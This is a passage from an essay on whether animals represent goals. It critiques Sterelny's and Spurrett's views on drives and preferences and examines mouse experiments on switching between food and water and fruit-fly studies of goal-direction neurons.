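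When Marcelo Dietrich and colleagues activated AgRP neurons in mice without food, the mice searched their cages and made repetitive movements until they could eat. So the state can be active when the outcome is absent. It also lasts, favours food over water and controls behaviour. The remaining test is whether it combines with knowledge to select new means. Mice with activated AgRP neurons will work for food in ways they have already learned, but a well-established habit would be enough to explain that. Passing the test would require an animal to use knowledge that it had never before used when in need. Some experiments on rats' appetite for salt come closer to showing this.

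### Why represent a drink?

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny asked why evolution would produce anything other than drives if drives can do so much, and answered that in most animals it probably didn't. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, reconstructs Sterelny's reasoning in order to criticise it.

Sterelny begins with beliefs. The simplest way to control behaviour is to link one response to one cue, as in the cockroach, which runs when hairs on its body detect a puff of air. This works well if the cue is reliable, but other animals can exploit it. Some fireflies approach a certain pattern of flashes to find a mate, and a predator that flashes the same pattern eats them. When other animals deceive in this way, it can help to combine several cues, as reed warblers do when they judge whether an egg is a cuckoo's, and to have more than one possible response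 to what the cues reveal. An animal that does both has internal states that track the world without being tied to any one behaviour, and these states begin to resemble beliefs.

One might expect the same reasoning to explain desires. Sterelny argues that it does not:

1. The parts of an animal share an interest in its survival and reproduction, so they have nothing to gain by deceiving one another.
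2. Natural selection will therefore tend to make the body's signals of need clear and trustworthy.
3. A trustworthy signal, such as the feeling of thirst, can drive a suitable response directly.
4. When two drives conflict, a fixed ranking can settle which one prevails, much as it did among the layers of Brooks's robots.
5. So an animal that represented drinks as goals might gain nothing over one that simply felt thirsty.

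Sterelny thinks preferences, meaning motivation by representations of the outside world, have advantages over drives. They free an animal from depending on how it feels at the moment, make choosing more efficient when it has many options, and let it manage with fewer motivational states. An animal with preferences can compromise between two needs instead of acting only on the stronger one. It can also learn to want something its ancestors never needed. Sterelny thinks our own lineage, and perhaps a few other species, gained these advantages, but that even in people the change from drives to preferences is incomplete.

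Several of these claims need more support than Sterelny gives them. It isn't obvious, for example, that the strongest drive alone must determine what an animal does. A thirsty and slightly hungry animal could choose a juicy fruit over plain water because both thirst and hunger push it toward the fruit.

### Signals that mislead without lying

Spurrett accepts most of what Sterelny says about beliefs but thinks it also applies to motivation. Even if the parts of a body gain nothing by deceiving one another, the signals between them can be unclear. Artificial sweeteners activate sugar receptors. Salt receptors respond partly to how much sodium is already in the body, so the same signal can mean different things. The body also has no single gauge of temperature. The skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, with about eight cold receptors to one warm on the nose and four to one on the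 cheeks, while the lips have almost none for cold. The brain has to combine many such signals to tell whether the body needs warming, just as Sterelny says the reed warbler combines signals about eggs.

In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett adds that the parts of an animal do not always share its interests. The genes in one individual can conflict, and most large animals carry other organisms that may benefit from manipulating them. In an extreme case, a liver fluke benefits by making its ant host climb a blade of grass.

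Spurrett argues that even an animal that knew exactly what it needed might not know what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A thirsty one can drink, or it can eat, because nearly all food contains water. Each option takes energy and time and carries some danger, and these differ in importance, since being a little hungry on many days matters far less than being eaten once. A fixed ranking that puts thirst above hunger doesn't help an animal choose between two waterholes when the nearer one has a lion beside it. The ranking also makes the animal predictable, so other animals can exploit it, as predators exploit the firefly's response to flashes.

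Spurrett's solution is for the animal to represent the expected value of its options and update these values as it learns what each action brings. This lets it compare different needs and risks. But keeping track of values takes time and energy, and Spurrett agrees that a fixed ranking of drives will often be good enough. Spurrett argues only that representing value is worthwhile when an animal can do many things whose drawbacks and benefits vary, which is truer of a mouse than of a roundworm.

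This reply is persuasive against Sterelny's second and fourth steps, but it gives a realist about goals less support than it may seem to. Spurrett deliberately sets a less demanding standard for preferences than Sterelny does, holding that they represent how much an option is worth and need not represent the goal itself. An animal could have preferences about some matters and not others. Spurrett mentions a creature that has detailed preferences among foods but switches between feeding and its other activities without using any preference. The switch from feeding to drinking would be the wrong place to look for a represented goal in such a creature, even though the creature represents value every time it chooses what to eat.

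## A hungry and thirsty mouse choosing between food and water

Aristotle asked whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would stay put and have neither. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, put mice in a similar position and recorded from hundreds of their neurons at once. They report a "persistent internal goal state" that guides what a mouse chooses next. According to the switching argument, an animal must have an internal state of this kind, and here researchers could observe it directly.

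### Two spouts and an odour

Richman and colleagues kept mice short of both food and water, held each mouse's head still, and placed two spouts at equal distances from its mouth. The left spout gave water and the right one gave salted liquid food. On about two-thirds of trials, an odour signalled that both were available, and the first spout the mouse licked delivered a small drop. On the other trials, a different odour signalled that there was no reward, and licking only delayed the next trial. The gap between trials varied from two to eight seconds, and the mouse couldn't predict when the next odour would come or which one it would be. Each session lasted hundreds of trials, until the mouse had had enough food and water.

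This arrangement suits the switching argument well because the surroundings are the same on every trial, and a mouse with its head fixed can't keep choosing water just because it is still standing near the water.

The salt was there to stop the liquid food from quenching thirst. There is little sign that it caused the switches itself by making the mice thirsty. The length of a run of food choices explained less than 1% of the variation in the length of the run of water choices that followed.

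### Long runs and sudden switches

Across 22 sessions with 15 mice, the mice typically chose the same reward many times in a row, then suddenly switched to the other. The lengths of these runs fitted a rule in which the mouse has about a 6% chance of switching after each reward, however long the run has lasted, which gives an average run of about 16 rewards. A latch that flips at random follows the same kind of rule, and a dwelling roundworm roughly does too. When hunger and thirst were about equal, the mice repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time.

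Richman and colleagues considered three simpler strategies. A mouse that fully satisfied one need before turning to the other would switch only once in a session, but these mice went back and forth. A mouse that always attended to its larger need would first even out the two needs and then alternate regularly, with a lag because food and water take time to affect the body. The real mice switched at irregular times, and earlier runs did not predict how long the next one would be. If a mouse chose each reward by tossing a fair coin, its runs would average two rewards and only about one in 33,000 would reach 16, compared with nearly four in ten under the 6% rule.

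The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water. But its previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did, and it usually chose the same reward again even when it needed the other one more.

Richman and colleagues' measure of need is open to question. They defined a mouse's thirst at any moment as how much more water it would drink in that session, and its hunger as how much more food it would eat. B. F. Skinner's complaint about drives applies here, because the drinking is the only evidence for the thirst. If anything, calculating need from the mouse's choices should have made it better at predicting them. However, a direct measure of what the body lacked might have predicted them better.

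Richman and colleagues included only mice that collected at least 30 rewards of each kind, so an animal that stuck almost entirely to one spout would not appear in the results. Fixing the mice's heads does not seem to have caused the long runs. In another version, six mice moved freely around a chamber. They had to press a lever and then cross to the opposite side to collect each reward, and their runs averaged about ten rewards.

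So something carries over from one choice to the next, and it is probably inside the mouse. It could be a single bit with no information about water, as in the latch robot.

### What the neurons were doing before the odour

Richman and colleagues inserted four thin probes into the brain of each of seven mice. The four probes had 1,536 recording channels in total and picked up 996 separate neurons in one session. The main analysis used recordings from the last second before each odour, when nothing had yet signalled a reward.

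The firing rates of about 20% of neurons carried information about the mouse's coming choice. These neurons were spread over the midbrain, the hypothalamus, the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select actions. On average, neurons in the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of this information than those in the cortex. The firing rates of most of the informative neurons also varied with other things, such as how full the mouse was.

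A decoder that used all the recorded neurons together could predict the coming choice with high accuracy. This could be misleading, because a neuron's firing and a mouse's preferences may both drift over an hour and so match by coincidence. Richman and colleagues therefore tested the decoder on trials shortly before and after each switch between food and water, when the two choices are close together in time, and it still predicted the choice.

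Two findings suggest that the activity was not just a trace of the last reward, such as a lingering taste. First, the decoder did equally well whether or not the previous trial had brought a reward. Second, around switches, activity just before the odour became a poor predictor of the coming choice, although activity just after each reward still clearly showed which reward the mouse had received. A trace of the last reward should have stayed clear in both periods.

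To follow the state over time, Richman and colleagues reduced it to a position on a line. They treated the firing rates of all the neurons as the coordinates of a point in a space with about 1,000 dimensions. They then drew a line between the average point before water choices and the average point before food choices, and called it the goal dimension. During a run, activity stayed near one end of this line, even on trials with no reward, and when the mouse switched, activity moved quickly towards the other end. The state therefore passes the test of persistence, though the line accounts for only about a tenth of the trial-to-trial variation in activity.

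### Artificial thirst

Decoding does not show that the mouse uses the state, so Richman and colleagues also used light to activate neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that detects when the blood is too concentrated and triggers thirst. Each burst lasted ten seconds.

Two mice that had eaten and drunk enough, and were ignoring the odour, sometimes began to choose water when the light came on. Two hungry mice that were taking food sometimes switched to water, but at other times the light made no difference. The mice kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

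This suggests that something outlasts the activation of the thirst neurons and keeps the mouse drinking. It could be a goal state or thirst that takes a while to fade. The AgRP neurons that drive hunger have a similar delayed effect.

Richman and colleagues then used light to activate the thirst neurons while recording brain activity, with the spouts out of reach and no odours. Over 61 bursts of light in two mice, activity moved on average towards the water end of the goal dimension, then drifted back slowly after each burst. It did not move significantly along a similar dimension separating the two odours. Some bursts seemed to produce a large shift and others almost none. A statistical comparison slightly favoured two distinct kinds of response over a single spread.

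These experiments are suggestive but incomplete evidence that the goal state passes the test of control, because they manipulated thirst rather than the goal state itself. Thirst neurons could affect a mouse's choice by one route and the mouse's position on the goal dimension by another. To show that the state controls the choice, an experimenter would have to push activity along the goal dimension without changing thirst, and see whether the mouse switched its choice.

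### A ball among valleys

Richman and colleagues explain this with a model in which the state of the brain is like a ball on a landscape. One valley stands for seeking water and gets deeper with thirst, and another stands for seeking food and gets deeper with hunger. A third valley stands for all the mouse's other needs, which is why a mouse that has had enough food and water stops responding. When the odour comes, the ball's position at that moment determines what the mouse does. Each drink makes the water valley slightly shallower after a delay.

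The ball rolls downhill, but random noise also pushes it about. In each short interval *dt*, its position *x* changes according to

$$x(t+dt)=x(t)-g\,\nabla U(x,t)\,dt+n\sqrt{dt}\;\xi$$

Here *U* is the height of the landscape, ∇*U* is its slope, and *ξ* is a random number drawn afresh each time for each direction of movement. The constants *g* and *n* set the strength of the slope and of the noise. The height is

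$$U=-\log\left(s\,T\,\varphi_w+s\,H\,\varphi_f+\varphi_o\right)$$

where *T* is thirst, *H* is hunger, *s* is another constant, and each *φ* is a bell-shaped curve centred on one of the three valleys. With too little noise the ball would stay in one valley indefinitely, and with too much it would wander between them all the time. The equations come from physics, where they describe how a grain of pollen drifts in water under the impact of molecules too small to see. In the brain, the noise would come from all the fast activity that has nothing to do with food or water.

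When hunger and thirst are equal, the probability that the ball is in the same valley *t* seconds after a choice is approximately

$$P(t)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+e^{-2\omega t}\right)$$

where *ω* is the rate at which the ball crosses from one valley to the other. The constants that Richman and colleagues fitted to their mice's choices give an *ω* of about 0.009 per second. The mouse would then repeat its choice 92% of the time after ten seconds, 79% after 30 seconds and 67% after a minute, although its needs have not changed at all. If it were three times as thirsty as it was hungry, then after ten seconds it would repeat a water choice 93% of the time and a food choice 90% of the time. Need has little effect on any one choice in the model, but the effect builds up over hundreds of them. These figures are only rough, because the formula assumes that the valleys are deep compared with the noise,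 and the fitted valleys are fairly shallow.

On this account, Buridan's ass would not starve, because it would usually be in a state that favored one option before anyone offered it a choice. If it were exactly balanced between the two states, noise would soon push it into one of them. Liqun Luo, who led the study, told The Transmitter that switching lets the mice meet both needs over time without getting trapped in indecision.

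The data support several of the model's predictions. Mice should switch more often after a longer wait, and they did when chance put more no-reward trials between two choices, though the fit was loose. The ball must cross the ridge for a mouse to switch, so activity should be near the middle of the goal dimension just before a switch, and it was. The ball should also sometimes approach the ridge and roll back. Richman and colleagues found such near misses in the recordings and argue that these would not occur if a signal from elsewhere in the brain forced each switch.

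This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the rival model they tested had too little noise to produce near misses. They acknowledge that a noisier rival would be harder to tell apart from their own. The match with the thirst experiments also depends partly on tuning. To get the closest fit, they made the slopes 3.3 times as strong as in the rest of the model, although they report similar behaviour without this change.

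### Is the landscape in the brain?

Richman and colleagues call their equations an informed guess. They recorded neural activity and worked out where it lay on the goal dimension. They did not measure the landscape or its valleys, but inferred them from how the activity tends to change.

We should expect a landscape to describe activity on the goal dimension, because one can be drawn for anything that moves along a single line and has a typical push at each point. Adding up the pushes from one end of the line to the other gives a hill whose slope matches them. In more dimensions this may be impossible. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) notes that higher-dimensional systems need not have a unique landscape of this kind. For example, if one group of neurons excites a second group, and the second inhibits the first, activity can go round in a loop, which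 no landscape can describe because it cannot slope downhill all the way round.

The landscape is therefore best understood as a description of the brain's tendencies. Richman and colleagues suggest that the brain might reshape it by releasing chemical signals over wide areas or by changing the strength of connections, but they didn't test either idea. There is more reason to call the ball real, since its position corresponds to activity they recorded. Someone could treat the valleys as a modeller's tool and still accept that the mouse has a lasting internal state.

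We also can't tell from the model what the state is about. We could relabel the "food" and "water" valleys "right" and "left" without changing any equation or prediction, just as we could relabel the latch's two states.

### Water, or a lick to the left?

Throughout the experiment, water was on the left and food was on the right, so any activity that predicts a choice of water also predicts a lick to the left. What Richman and colleagues call a goal state could be a planned movement that the mouse holds ready until the odour comes. On a measure of specificity like the one Pohl and colleagues proposed, "water or food" and "left or right" would get the same score. Reversing the sides for half the mice wouldn't have helped much, because the decoder learned each mouse's activity separately.

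Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *INGEsT*, raise this objection, writing that the fixed sides "cannot exclude" an effect of direction on the neurons. Richman and colleagues do report several controls that bear on it:

- They used activity from before the odour and left out trials in which the mouse licked early. This excludes the act of licking, but a plan to lick would come before the odour too.
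- They filmed the mice and tried to predict choices from the movements of the face and body. The films did predict the coming choice, but less well than the neurons did. So visible movement does not account for all of the signal, though a plan need not be visible, and the slight movements that gave the choice away might be signs of one.
- Freely moving mice also made long runs of choices, and they had to do much more than lick in one direction. However, Richman and colleagues did not record from neurons in this version, and the levers and spouts stayed in the same places.
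- Artificial thirst shifted activity towards the water end of the goal dimension when there were no spouts to lick.

The thirst experiment is the most persuasive of these, because a mouse has little reason to plan a lick with no spout in reach. But the mice had learned over many sessions that water was on the left, so thirst alone might have made them prepare to lick that way out of habit.

The locations of the informative neurons are mixed evidence for a plan to lick. Some were in a movement-related layer of the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, which fits such a plan. But others were in parts of the hypothalamus involved in hunger and thirst, and the one layer of the secondary motor cortex for which Richman and colleagues give a result was not significantly informative.

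Part of the signal could also be thirst itself. Richman and colleagues found that the activity pattern produced by artificial thirst was slightly stronger before water choices than before food choices, and weakened as the mice drank. The state can't simply be a record of what the body lacks, because a mouse's deficits change one drop at a time and the state changes suddenly. But the brain might amplify a small difference between two drives until one dominates, and then hold the result for a while. NSM and the cells it suppresses seem to do something similar in the roundworm. The mouse's state would then be a persistent drive, and the mouse would not need to represent water as an outcome.

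The task also gave the mice only one way of getting each reward, so it couldn't show whether the state would lead them to choose other ways. If a mouse in the water state licked right when the water moved to the right, or pressed a lever when licking stopped working, the state would be closer to meeting Ward's criterion for a directive representation.

### Later experiments

Zhao and colleagues built a chamber that partly separates reward from direction. A hungry mouse poked its nose into a port on the left or the right to get a food pellet, and the working port changed sides after every five successful pokes. The researchers recorded 68 neurons in the insular cortex, a region that receives information about the state of the body. One neuron fired more strongly before the mouse collected a pellet if the mouse had poked the left port. Another fired while the mouse was eating, whichever port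 it had poked. They found similar neurons when the mouse was working for water.

So direction can affect a neuron's activity even when the reward stays the same, which makes the objection to the earlier experiment a serious one. But Zhao and colleagues describe only a few neurons from a single mouse, which preferred the left-hand port. These neurons were also active around the time the mouse collected or consumed a reward, so the results aren't evidence about a state that lasts from one choice to the next.

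In another task, a poke on either side made both food and water available. One neuron was active around drinking, both on a day the mouse was short of water and on a day it was short of food, but it did not respond consistently to collecting pellets. Since the same poke could lead to either reward, this neuron's activity is harder to explain as a plan for the poke, though it might still reflect the movements of drinking.

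Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that hunger and thirst produce distinct activity in the brains of young mice before the animals are mature enough to seek food and water for themselves. The difference was still there in adults that had lived on a liquid diet combining food and water. Those mice had no need to choose between eating and drinking, so the difference is unlikely to be a plan for a particular movement, such as going left or right. But an animal's brain could distinguish the two needs without representing what would satisfy them.

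Some drinking-related neurons are also quite specific. In the Max Planck Society's *Thirst and hunger neurons*, Federica Fermani describes a group in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and motivation, that regulates only the desire to drink. Mice drank more when Fermani's team activated these neurons and less when the team suppressed them. A neighbouring group affected both thirst and hunger. These experiments intervened directly on a specific state, but *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits*, the underlying study, recorded the neurons' responses to food and water in separate conditions, so it leaves open how a mouse that wants both chooses one.

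What matters may instead be the current value of each reward. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025) describes an experiment in which one tone signalled food and another signalled water. The same set of dopamine neurons responded differently to the two tones depending on the mouse's need. Many dopamine neurons lie in the ventral tegmental area, one of the places where Richman and colleagues found information about the coming choice. Some of that information might therefore be about each spout's current value, and Spurrett thinks animals can represent such values without representing a goal. But the mice in the tone experiment were short of either food or water during the tests, never both, and the tone determined which port would deliver a reward.

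None of these studies repeats the original choice with food and water changing sides. An experiment could do this with two "go" odours, presented in random order, one meaning that water is on the left and the other that it is on the right. A mouse could then settle on water before the odour, but could not yet know which way to lick. If its brain activity in the last second before the odour still predicted whether it would choose food or water, the signal could not be a plan to lick left or right.

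## A fruit fly keeping to a chosen direction

Richman and colleagues made mice thirsty but did not change the supposed goal state itself. Neuroscientists have come much closer to doing that in fruit flies. They found a group of nerve cells whose activity matches the direction a fly is trying to take, and when they shifted that activity with a laser, the fly set off in a new direction. They also know which cells receive this signal and can describe how those cells convert it into a left or right turn.

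### Steering by a bar of light

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, tethered flies so that each could walk in place on a small foam ball floating on air. A curved screen around the fly showed a single bright bar. When the fly turned, the bar moved around it by the same amount in the opposite direction, as the sun seems to when a person turns, so the fly could use the bar to tell which way it was facing. Warm, hungry flies in this set-up often walk for hundreds of body lengths in a nearly straight line by keeping the bar at the same angle, which biologists call menotaxis. The angle varies from fly to fly and seems to be arbitrary.

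A fly can walk straight without having a goal. If it always kept the bar 70° to its left, it could be a reactive system with that angle built into its wiring. But in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg et al., 2024), flies in a similar set-up walked one way for a while and then changed to another direction. A built-in angle can't explain that change, so something that varies inside the fly must help to set its course. This brings us to step 4 of the switching argument, and in flies researchers can look for that internal state.

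### Two bumps of activity

The search led to the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain. One of them contains a ring of cells called EPG neurons. The cells in one part of the ring are the most active, and this "bump" of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns, rather like a compass needle. Cells called FC2 neurons lie in a row of columns across another structure, the fan-shaped body. They also have a bump, which moves from side to side, and the width of the row represents the full circle of directions.

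While a fly is on course, its heading and its goal are the same direction, so either bump could stand for either one. To separate them, Mussells Pires and colleagues suddenly moved the bar by 90°, as if the fly had been turned, then held it still for two seconds. The EPG bump moved by about 90°, while the FC2 bump, on average, stayed where it was. The fly then typically slowed down and turned back to its old course.

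The main analysis used only 7% of the trials (14 for EPG and 17 for FC2), partly because it required the fly to return to its old heading afterwards. This condition makes sense for studying flies whose goal has not changed, but it also risks selecting the trials that suit the theory. Dropping it, along with the condition that the fly had been walking straight beforehand, raised the share to 59%, and the results were much the same.

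FC2 activity therefore does not simply track the fly's current heading. It could still be a running average of recent headings, with no influence on where the fly goes next. Mussells Pires and colleagues tested this by engineering flies whose FC2 neurons responded to light, then aiming a laser alternately at two places about half the row's width apart, for 30 seconds at a time. If the position of the bump sets the goal, the fly should adopt two nearly opposite headings. In 16 flies, the headings for the two places differed by 166° on average, close to the 173° expected from the laser's exact positions. Ten flies without the light-sensitive protein showed no such effect.

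When stimulated with the laser, the flies turned until they reached a certain heading and then tended to keep to it. They took longer to get there if they started further away. Flies that had been standing still were slower or less likely to respond. So the stimulation changed where the turning ended, which is what we would expect if it changed a goal rather than simply triggering a turn to the left or right.

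### Turning two directions into one movement

To head east, a fly must turn right if it is facing north and left if it is facing south. Its brain therefore has to convert a direction relative to the world ("allocentric") into one relative to its body ("egocentric"). PFL3 neurons make this conversion. They receive heading signals that originate in the EPG neurons and goal signals from the FC2 neurons. A fly has 24 PFL3 neurons, 12 that promote right turns and 12 that promote left turns.

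In each column of the fan-shaped body, a right-turn cell and a left-turn cell receive the same goal signal but heading signals that are shifted in opposite directions. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a 2021 map of the fly's wiring, put this shift at about 90°, and Westeinde and colleagues later put it at 67.5°.

Suppose we measure directions clockwise from the bar. Let *g* be the goal, *h* the heading, *φ* the shift and *x* the direction that a particular column stands for. The goal signal across the columns is a wave, cos(*x* − *g*), with its peak at the goal. The heading signal is cos(*x* − *h* − *φ*) for the right-turn cells and cos(*x* − *h* + *φ*) for the left-turn cells. In a simplified model, each cell adds its two inputs and squares the result. Adding up the right-turn cells across *N* evenly spaced columns gives

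$$R=\sum_x\big[\cos(x-g)+\cos(x-h-\varphi)\big]^2=N\big[1+\cos(g-h-\varphi)\big]$$

When we expand the square, each squared cosine adds up to *N*/2 over the columns, and twice the product of the two cosines adds up to *N* cos(*g* − *h* − *φ*). The total for the left-turn cells, *L*, is the same with +*φ* in place of −*φ*. The steering signal is the difference:

$$R-L=2N\sin(g-h)\sin\varphi$$

Suppose there are 12 columns, the shift is 67.5°, and the fly's goal is 90°, which means walking with the bar directly to its left.

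| Heading | Right-turn total | Left-turn total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 21.5 | 10.4 | +11.1 | Turn right |
| 90° | 16.6 | 16.6 | 0 | Keep straight |
| 180° | 0.9 | 23.1 | −22.2 | Turn left |
| 270° | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0 | No turn |

The squaring is essential because it adds the product of the goal wave and the heading wave to each side's total. That product is largest when the waves overlap, and when the fly is off course they overlap more on one side than on the other, so the totals differ and the fly turns. If the cells only added their inputs, the left and right totals would always be equal and the fly would never turn. Over evenly spaced columns, a wave has as much above zero as below it, so each wave would add up to zero wherever its peak was. Background activity in every cell wouldn't help, because it would raise both totals equally.

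Real PFL3 neurons don't square their inputs exactly. Mussells Pires and colleagues measured how their firing rate depends on their voltage and fitted a curve that starts almost flat and becomes steeper:

$$f(u)=a\log\!\left(1+e^{\,b(u+c)}\right)$$

Here *u* is the combined input and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. This upward-bending curve has much the same effect as squaring. Using this curve, their model explained 95% of the variation in the cells' average responses to different headings and goals, but only about 30% of the moment-to-moment variation in firing. Westeinde and colleagues found the goal's effect in the cells' firing rates but not in their voltage, which suggests that the bend arises in the step from voltage to firing.

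### Evidence that the fly uses the comparison

When the right-turn cells became more active than the left-turn cells, the fly turned right about a tenth of a second later. Stimulating PFL3 neurons on one side made the fly turn to that side in 92% of trials.

Mussells Pires and colleagues also gave flies a memory task. Air blew on a fly from a constant direction in its virtual world for 30 seconds, and the fly turned to face into it. The air then stopped and the bar jumped by 180°. Flies typically turned back to the direction that had been upwind, and some could do this for all six directions tested. Flies with silenced EPG neurons still faced into the wind but did not return to that direction afterwards. A fly therefore needs its compass to return to a remembered direction, though it seems to face into a wind it can feel by reaction alone.

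Silencing roughly ten of the 24 PFL3 neurons made a fly lose about one of the six directions or less on this task. The model predicts a loss of about this size, because the remaining cells can still steer the fly in most directions.

PFL3 neurons connect to DNa02, a neuron that carries steering signals out of the brain. According to *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, DNa02 also receives steering signals that smells and temperature produce directly. A turn can therefore come from the fly's goal, from something it senses at that moment, or from both.

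### Facing exactly the wrong way

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the calculation. A fly facing directly away from its goal gets no steering signal and could get stuck there. Engineers who build similar devices call this problem "false nulling". Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn fast when they face the wrong way. A related set of cells, PFL2 neurons, was most active at those moments. Activating these cells made flies turn in a direction that was hard to predict, and step backwards if they had been walking forwards. PFL2 neurons seem to make the fly turn faster without setting the direction.

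FC2 neurons connect to PFL2 as well as PFL3 neurons, so one signal may help control both the direction and the speed of a turn. The FC2 signal is therefore more like the stored number in a newer thermostat, which several parts of the device can use, than the contact in an old one, which does only one thing.

The height of the goal wave may matter as well as its position. If we multiply the wave by *d*, the steering signal becomes 2*Nd* sin(*g* − *h*) sin *φ*. This changes how strongly the fly corrects its course, but not the direction it aims for. Westeinde and colleagues saw flies correct some jumps of the bar and ignore others. The voltage of PFL2 and PFL3 neurons changed more after jumps that a steadily walking fly corrected than after jumps that a wandering fly ignored. The researchers suggest that the brain can adjust the strength of these cells' inputs to match how committed the fly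 is to its goal. If so, a fly might have a goal even when it is steering only weakly toward it.

### Where is the goal when the fly is not pursuing it?

Mussells Pires and colleagues think FC2 neurons pass a goal on to the steering circuit, but warn that the neurons' activity "need not store the fly's goal". The bump of activity sometimes drifted although the fly seemed to have the same goal over a longer period. The memory of the goal could lie in the strength of the connections to FC2 neurons, or in some chemical change inside the cells, and neither would necessarily show up in the recordings. Westeinde and colleagues add that dozens of other cell types in the fan-shaped body have the right anatomy to represent a goal.

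In a later study, *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025) kept tethered flies alive on foam balls by feeding them drops of sugar solution. Of the 81 flies in the first experiment, 26 lived for at least a week. Many of these kept to roughly the same direction for days, which makes the question of storage more pressing. One ended up 264 metres from its start in the virtual world, about 88,000 body lengths. In a second experiment, with 19 flies, the bar jumped by 90° every hour for at least six days. The flies tended to turn back towards their old course, though on average not all the way.

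Weisman and colleagues then removed the bar for 12 hours on some nights. The flies walked in circles in the dark, but in the morning they resumed much the same direction. Their courses before and after a dark night differed by 29° on average, compared with 24° when the bar had stayed on. Random courses would differ by 90° on average. Even with the bar in view, flies sometimes headed in another direction for half a day or more before they resumed their usual one. So whatever keeps the fly's long-term direction can last while the fly does something else, and an observer who watched only at those times would have missed it.

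Nobody has recorded brain activity during this long-term behaviour, and it may not involve FC2 neurons. Weisman and colleagues suggest that a chance asymmetry in how each fly's brain develops could make it favour one direction for life. The fly would then be more like a thermostat with a fixed setting, and the term "chosen direction" would be misleading.

For the same view of the bar, the EPG bump in the compass sits at different positions in different flies, and in half-hour experiments it sometimes shifts within one fly. If the fly stores its goal relative to this compass, then either the compass must stay aligned through a night of darkness or the stored goal must shift with it.

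Mitchell and Webb (2026), in *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, explain that the direction represented by a goal cell, such as FC2, depends on which steering cells it drives and which compass cells send input to those steering cells. If the compass shifts, the same goal activity will send the insect in a different direction. In one simulation, Mitchell and Webb labelled the goal cells with directions 180° away from those their connections implied. The model insect made the right sort of turns but followed a course well away from the instructed direction.

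This makes FC2 activity different from the latch's two states, which we could call "water" and "food" or 0 and 1 without changing anything. Once we know how the compass lines up with the world, we can work out from the wiring which direction each part of the FC2 row stands for, and a wrong label leads to wrong predictions. Before the laser experiment, Mussells Pires and colleagues could predict the angle between a fly's two headings, but not either heading relative to the bar, because the compass's alignment varies between flies.

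### Leaving an odour and coming back

A fly following a smell changes course far more often than one keeping to a chosen direction. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) had flies walk in darkness in a steady virtual wind, along a strip 50 mm wide that smelled of apple cider vinegar. The flies followed one edge of the strip, whereas a simple reaction would be to walk upwind while the smell lasted. They left the strip after about five seconds on average, wandered in clean air, came back and left again. Some trips took them hundreds of millimetres away, and the way back was usually more direct than the way out.

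Outside the strip the air was clean, and the fly couldn't tell from the wind where the smell was. Yet it walked away and then turned back. It did the same when the strip ran at 45° or 90° to the wind, so a single rule such as "walk across the wind" can't explain the returns. When Siliciano and colleagues removed a slanting strip while the fly was outside it, the fly kept heading in the direction it had previously taken to get back. Like the salmon making for a dried-up stream, it was heading for something that no longer existed, and it continued even when this took it hundreds of millimetres from where it had last smelled vinegar.

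Siliciano and colleagues built a model in which the fly alternates between a "leaving" state and a "returning" state, each with its own remembered direction. The fly updates one memory whenever it leaves the smell and the other whenever it enters. The model reproduced the flies' paths well. It did much worse without the memory for returning, but it still worked without continued updates to the memory for leaving.

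They then recorded from EPG and FC2 neurons at the same time in six flies. To stop the flies finding the smell by accident, they sometimes moved the strip further away as a fly was returning. While the fly was in the smell, and as it first walked out, the FC2 bump matched its heading. The bump then swung towards the edge of the strip several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing FC2 neurons made flies worse at following the strip.

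These results support the switching argument for only one of the two behaviours, returning. An internal signal points in a particular direction before the fly starts to return, and the fly needs the cells that carry this signal. But Siliciano and colleagues found no evidence that FC2 neurons signal the direction for leaving. Other cells might do so, or the fly might react to the smell by surging upwind while its goal of returning has no effect. The fly may therefore alternate between two coherent behaviours while representing a goal for only one of them, so its path alone doesn't show that it represents two goals.

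The recordings also complicate the idea that FC2 neurons are goal cells. Their activity seems to follow the fly's heading inside the smell, but outside the smell it can signal where the fly is to go. A researcher who always read FC2 activity as a goal would therefore be wrong for part of every trip. Shea imagined a rat whose place cell changes roles in much the same way.

### How thin a goal is a direction?

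FC2 activity does well on most of the five tests. It usually keeps its position when the fly turns off course, although it can drift and may not be where the fly stores its goal. It is specific to a direction, and moving it changes where the fly heads. It can also point to a direction the fly isn't facing, or to an odor edge the fly can't smell.

The test of new means is harder to judge. The steering circuit combines the goal with the current heading, so the fly can turn left or right as needed. If Ward is right that two behaviours differ when the part receiving the signal treats them differently, left and right turns may count as two behaviours. But heating and cooling would then also count as two in a thermostat that could do both. None of these experiments shows a fly combining separate pieces of knowledge to find a new way of reaching its goal, as Papineau's primate would have to.

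Even so, the fly experiments are better evidence for realism than the mouse experiments. When researchers moved activity from one part of a fly's brain to another, the direction the fly was trying to go changed. An instrumentalist can still value describing the fly as "trying" only for the predictions it allows, but some of those predictions were about what would happen if someone changed a particular part of the fly. It is hard to see why they succeeded unless the description is true of something about that part. A thermostat's set point passes the same sort of test, so the result does not show that flies have goals in any richer sense than thermostats do. However, the fly can acquire a new direction from its own experience, as when the wind stops or it crosses the edge of a smell.

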